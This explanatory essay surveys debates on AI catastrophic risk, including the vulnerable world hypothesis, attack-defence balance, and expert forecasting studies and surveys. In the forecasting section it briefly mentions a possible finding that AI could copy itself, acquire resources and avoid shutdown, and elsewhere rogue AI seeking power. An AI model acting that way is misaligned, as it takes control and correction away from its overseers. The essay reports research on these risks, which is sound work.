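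Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His thought experiment supports this modest claim well. But the thought experiment does not show how likely a black ball is, so nobody can use it to quantify the risk from AI.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is very hard to prove, so it may not be what has protected us. He also thinks an urn is at best a crude model of invention, because people build new technologies from existing ones and can partly predict where research will lead. He proposes mapping possible technologies so that governments can identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. Such a map could also guide attackers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people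 who wanted power to found what became the leading AI companies.

Nielsen describes an opposite view, the "friendly world hypothesis", that humanity is extremely unlikely to find a technology that makes humanity's destruction nearly inevitable. One argument for it is that if something simple could destroy the world, it would have happened by chance already. For example, water has had billions of years to turn into a form that freezes every ocean, and it hasn't. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules have arisen by chance, whereas a scientist who understands them can search for the dangerous ones. This reply is strong, and it matters more if AI makes such searches faster.

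People disagree most fiercely about remedies. Bostrom argues that protecting the world against every possible black ball would require far more surveillance and much stronger global government. A reader commenting on the forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that this claim is conditional. The case for these measures is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and Bostrom also discusses their dangers. Ćirković fears that oppressive governments help create people who want to destroy everything. If he is right, mass surveillance could make each attempt less likely to succeed but increase the number of attempts.

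### Attack or defence

A technology that helps both attackers and defenders can shift the advantage to either side. In computer security, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. But defenders can study their own code, watch their own systems and send one fix to millions of computers.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may depend on how good it is at finding flaws. Suppose an attacker picks ten of a program's flaws at random, without knowing which ones the defenders have fixed. If the defenders have fixed 90 per cent of them, the attacker has about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten still works (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they have fixed 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. An AI that finds most flaws may therefore leave defenders vulnerable, but one that finds nearly all of them could make defenders safer than they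 were before AI. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe predicted such a pattern in 2019, with growing investment by both sides favouring attackers at first and defenders later.

The calculation holds only if users install the fixes and programmers don't add new flaws as quickly as the old ones disappear. Both conditions are doubtful, since many organisations run old software and AI now produces enormous amounts of new code. Even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, a catastrophe could happen before then.

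Defence may be harder in biology than in software, because vaccines reach people much more slowly than software fixes reach computers. Defenders can partly make up for this by blocking attacks earlier. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and AI developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues report that removing such material can be ten times as effective as protections added afterwards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm, although it may also make the model worse at useful work. They still consider the overall balance between attack and defence uncertain, and most measures to help society withstand AI-related harm largely untested.

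The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones, so that a disease monitoring system, for example, exists before cheap tools for designing viruses. Nielsen points out that markets provide too little protection, because a company that prevents a pandemic cannot charge everyone who benefits. He suggests making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, perhaps through a tax. A tax could work for frequent, measurable harms such as fraud, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because the company responsible could go bankrupt after paying for only a fraction of the damage.

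### Counting the benefits

AI could directly reduce the danger by preventing false alarms of nuclear attack, helping doctors contain a natural epidemic, or catching errors made by tired people. An estimate of marginal risk that leaves out these benefits will be too high.

A system can prevent many small accidents and still make a large one more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the people who run a country's power grids make 100 mistakes a year, each of which kills one person. An AI system reduces this to 20, but because every grid uses it, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a shared failure that kills 5,000. The expected number of deaths falls from 100 a year to 70 (20 plus 1 per cent of 5,000). The system saves 30 lives a year on average, but it creates a risk of mass death that did not exist before. If the shared failure killed more than 8,000 people, expected deaths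 would be higher with the system than without it.

People can accept all of these figures and still disagree about whether to use the system. Someone who counts only average deaths will want to use it, but others may refuse because a country can cope with 100 separate deaths more easily than with 5,000 at once. The case for caution is even stronger when the possible loss is existential because, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody could learn from the mistake and build better safeguards.

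Other benefits, such as cheaper goods and new treatments for cancer, don't make a catastrophe less likely but may be worth some added risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps can't be used to weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. How much users lose depends on whether they need the dangerous ability. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of how to alter viruses, a hospital that uses the model to read X-rays loses nothing, but a vaccine laboratory might lose a great deal.

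## What concerned and sceptical experts disagree about

Any estimate of what AI adds to the danger relies partly on judgment, and experts' judgments differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The same survey found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it. A better test is to have informed people on both sides argue at length and see whether anyone changes their mind.

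### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran such a test in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts on the subject. The concerned group were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them, and others came through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members take the risks from AI seriously.

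The participants read, made forecasts and debated for eight weeks. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The table gives each group's median answers:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought | 90% | 88% |
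| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's forecast fell by five percentage points, but the sceptics' arguments may have contributed little to the change. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

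In these forecasts, catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count, so the forecasts leave out one of the main ways people directing AI could ruin humanity's future.

The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned person from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

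Two imaginary people illustrate how informative the better questions were. A concerned person starts with a forecast of 25 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring event by 2030, which would lower her forecast to 6.2 per cent. If it doesn't happen, her forecast rises to 29.7 per cent. A sceptic starts at 1 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of an alarming event, which would raise his forecast to 3.4 per cent. If it doesn't happen, his forecast falls to 0.4 per cent. Most likely neither event happens, and the two end up slightly further apart than they began.

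The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared most about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence about lethal technologies bears directly on misuse because it concerns what a human attacker could do.

### Different starting points

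The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group began by observing that other species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. This comparison applies to rogue AI, not misuse.

The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a forum post summarising the study, disagreed about whether this was a fault. One suggested that people who predict a break with precedent have to explain why it will happen, while sceptics only need to point to the record. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whichever side has to make them.

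A third reader noticed that the concerned group had described survival, rather than extinction, as the outcome that needs many things to go right. The estimated risk depends heavily on which outcome people treat as the default. If ten independent things each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, all ten will happen about 11 per cent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 11 per cent if catastrophe requires all ten, but about 89 per cent if survival requires them.

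The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The severe harms in that question included extinction, the loss of half the population, very low well-being and some harms from misuse. So the two sides disagree partly about when harm might occur and how bad it must be to count.

A sceptic could give a low forecast and still be concerned. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. Even the sceptics' final median forecast of 0.12 per cent would mean about ten million expected deaths if it were the chance that everyone alive today would die.

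### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2023 project followed a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

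Outside AI, expecting rapid change was a mistake. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The sceptics' tendency to expect slow change is therefore reasonable in general, but it made forecasts about AI less accurate.

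These scores don't show whose view of catastrophe is right. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone can also predict test scores correctly but misjudge how much harm the technology will do.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI roughly every month. Frequent forecasts should make it easier to see whether people change their minds as AI improves.

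### What podcast guests argue about

Koçak and colleagues studied the disagreement by using language models to analyse almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind them. Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

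The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions could not both be true. In each pair, they looked for the "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. If people disagreed about every type of premise equally often, the two columns below would match:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
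|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly disagree about what will happen and what would cause it, and the rest of their disagreement is about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones in time. LeCun's argument about personal assistants relies partly on the history of countermeasures, and the two also disagree about whether that history applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

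This matches what the institute found by a very different method. But values may matter so little here because almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible. People might disagree much more about values if the question were how many new medicines to give up to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. When the podcast's guests discussed AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, although the sample was too small to be sure.

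### The people who say the danger is misuse

Eight speakers on the podcast argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from people misusing them. They said the harm comes from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies, such as those about surveillance, manipulation and weapons. Koçak and colleagues list this argument on the optimistic side of the debate about existential risk.

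The eight "optimists" are optimistic only about rogue AI, and they agree with the pessimists that humans could cause a disaster with AI. Seven speakers on the pessimistic side argued that a few states or companies could use powerful AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently. Three argued that AI makes destructive abilities easier to acquire for people who want to do as much harm as possible. The two sides disagree about whether to worry about misuse instead of rogue AI, or whether misuse makes the danger from rogue AI worse.

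The labels can therefore mislead, and counting optimists and pessimists does not show how many people expect supervised AI to cause serious harm. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine concluded that current risks come more from human misuse and unreliable systems than from AI being too capable. The models classed this conclusion as both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems.

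The podcast is also a narrow sample. One host chose the guests, many of whom work in technology, and people may argue differently in an interview than in a careful paper. The models summarised each speaker before extracting the arguments, and for 76 per cent of conclusions they inferred at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, not the recordings. They did not check the later step in which models identified what each pair of speakers disagreed about.

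### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of their 272 experts completed all three. The experts estimated the severity only of risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming practical safeguards. They also chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks.

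Misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was among the top three concerns of 26.8 per cent of experts, more than any other risk. Experts put the chance of this misuse causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 per cent without new safeguards and 12 per cent with them. Concentration of power came second, at 23.5 per cent, and its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 18 to 11 per cent with safeguards.

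Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence came third, at 22.1 per cent. That category covered large campaigns to sway politics and the public, but no category dealt specifically with an AI adviser that secretly influences a minister. Over-reliance came eighth among the concerns but only 20th by severity, perhaps partly because of how the researchers divided up the risks. If officers trusted a faulty targeting system and started a war, an expert might well have counted the deaths under weapons rather than over-reliance.

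Only just over a quarter of the experts included the most common concern in their top three. They agreed more about who is exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. They rated users as highly vulnerable but at most moderately responsible, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. Laws that rely on users to catch an AI system's mistakes fit poorly with that view. On severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is.

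### Why these percentages are not measurements

The figures from Saeri and colleagues are averages of expert opinion, with no past AI catastrophes to check them against. For weapons and cyberattacks, the margin of error runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, but it reflects only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. If such experts tend to worry too much or too little, the whole range will be too high or too low.

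The experts surveyed may worry too much. Only 20 per cent of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and some other participants put themselves forward. People worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. Earlier research found that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. By the later rounds, the experts had seen one another's answers, so their agreement in those rounds is not independent confirmation.

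The results also depend on the definition of a catastrophe. The researchers first set the threshold for financial loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run, partly because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. With the lower threshold, experts could have called some catastrophes almost certain without expecting anything new to happen.

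The study did not ask experts for the overall chance of a catastrophe, and readers cannot find it by simply combining the figures for individual risks, because one event could belong to several categories. Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same few events accounted for all the risks, the overall chance would be only about 22 per cent, the figure for the most dangerous risk.

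*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide how little people know. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A decision-maker who hears only a figure in the middle of that range cannot tell whether someone has examined the whole die or is guessing about half of it.
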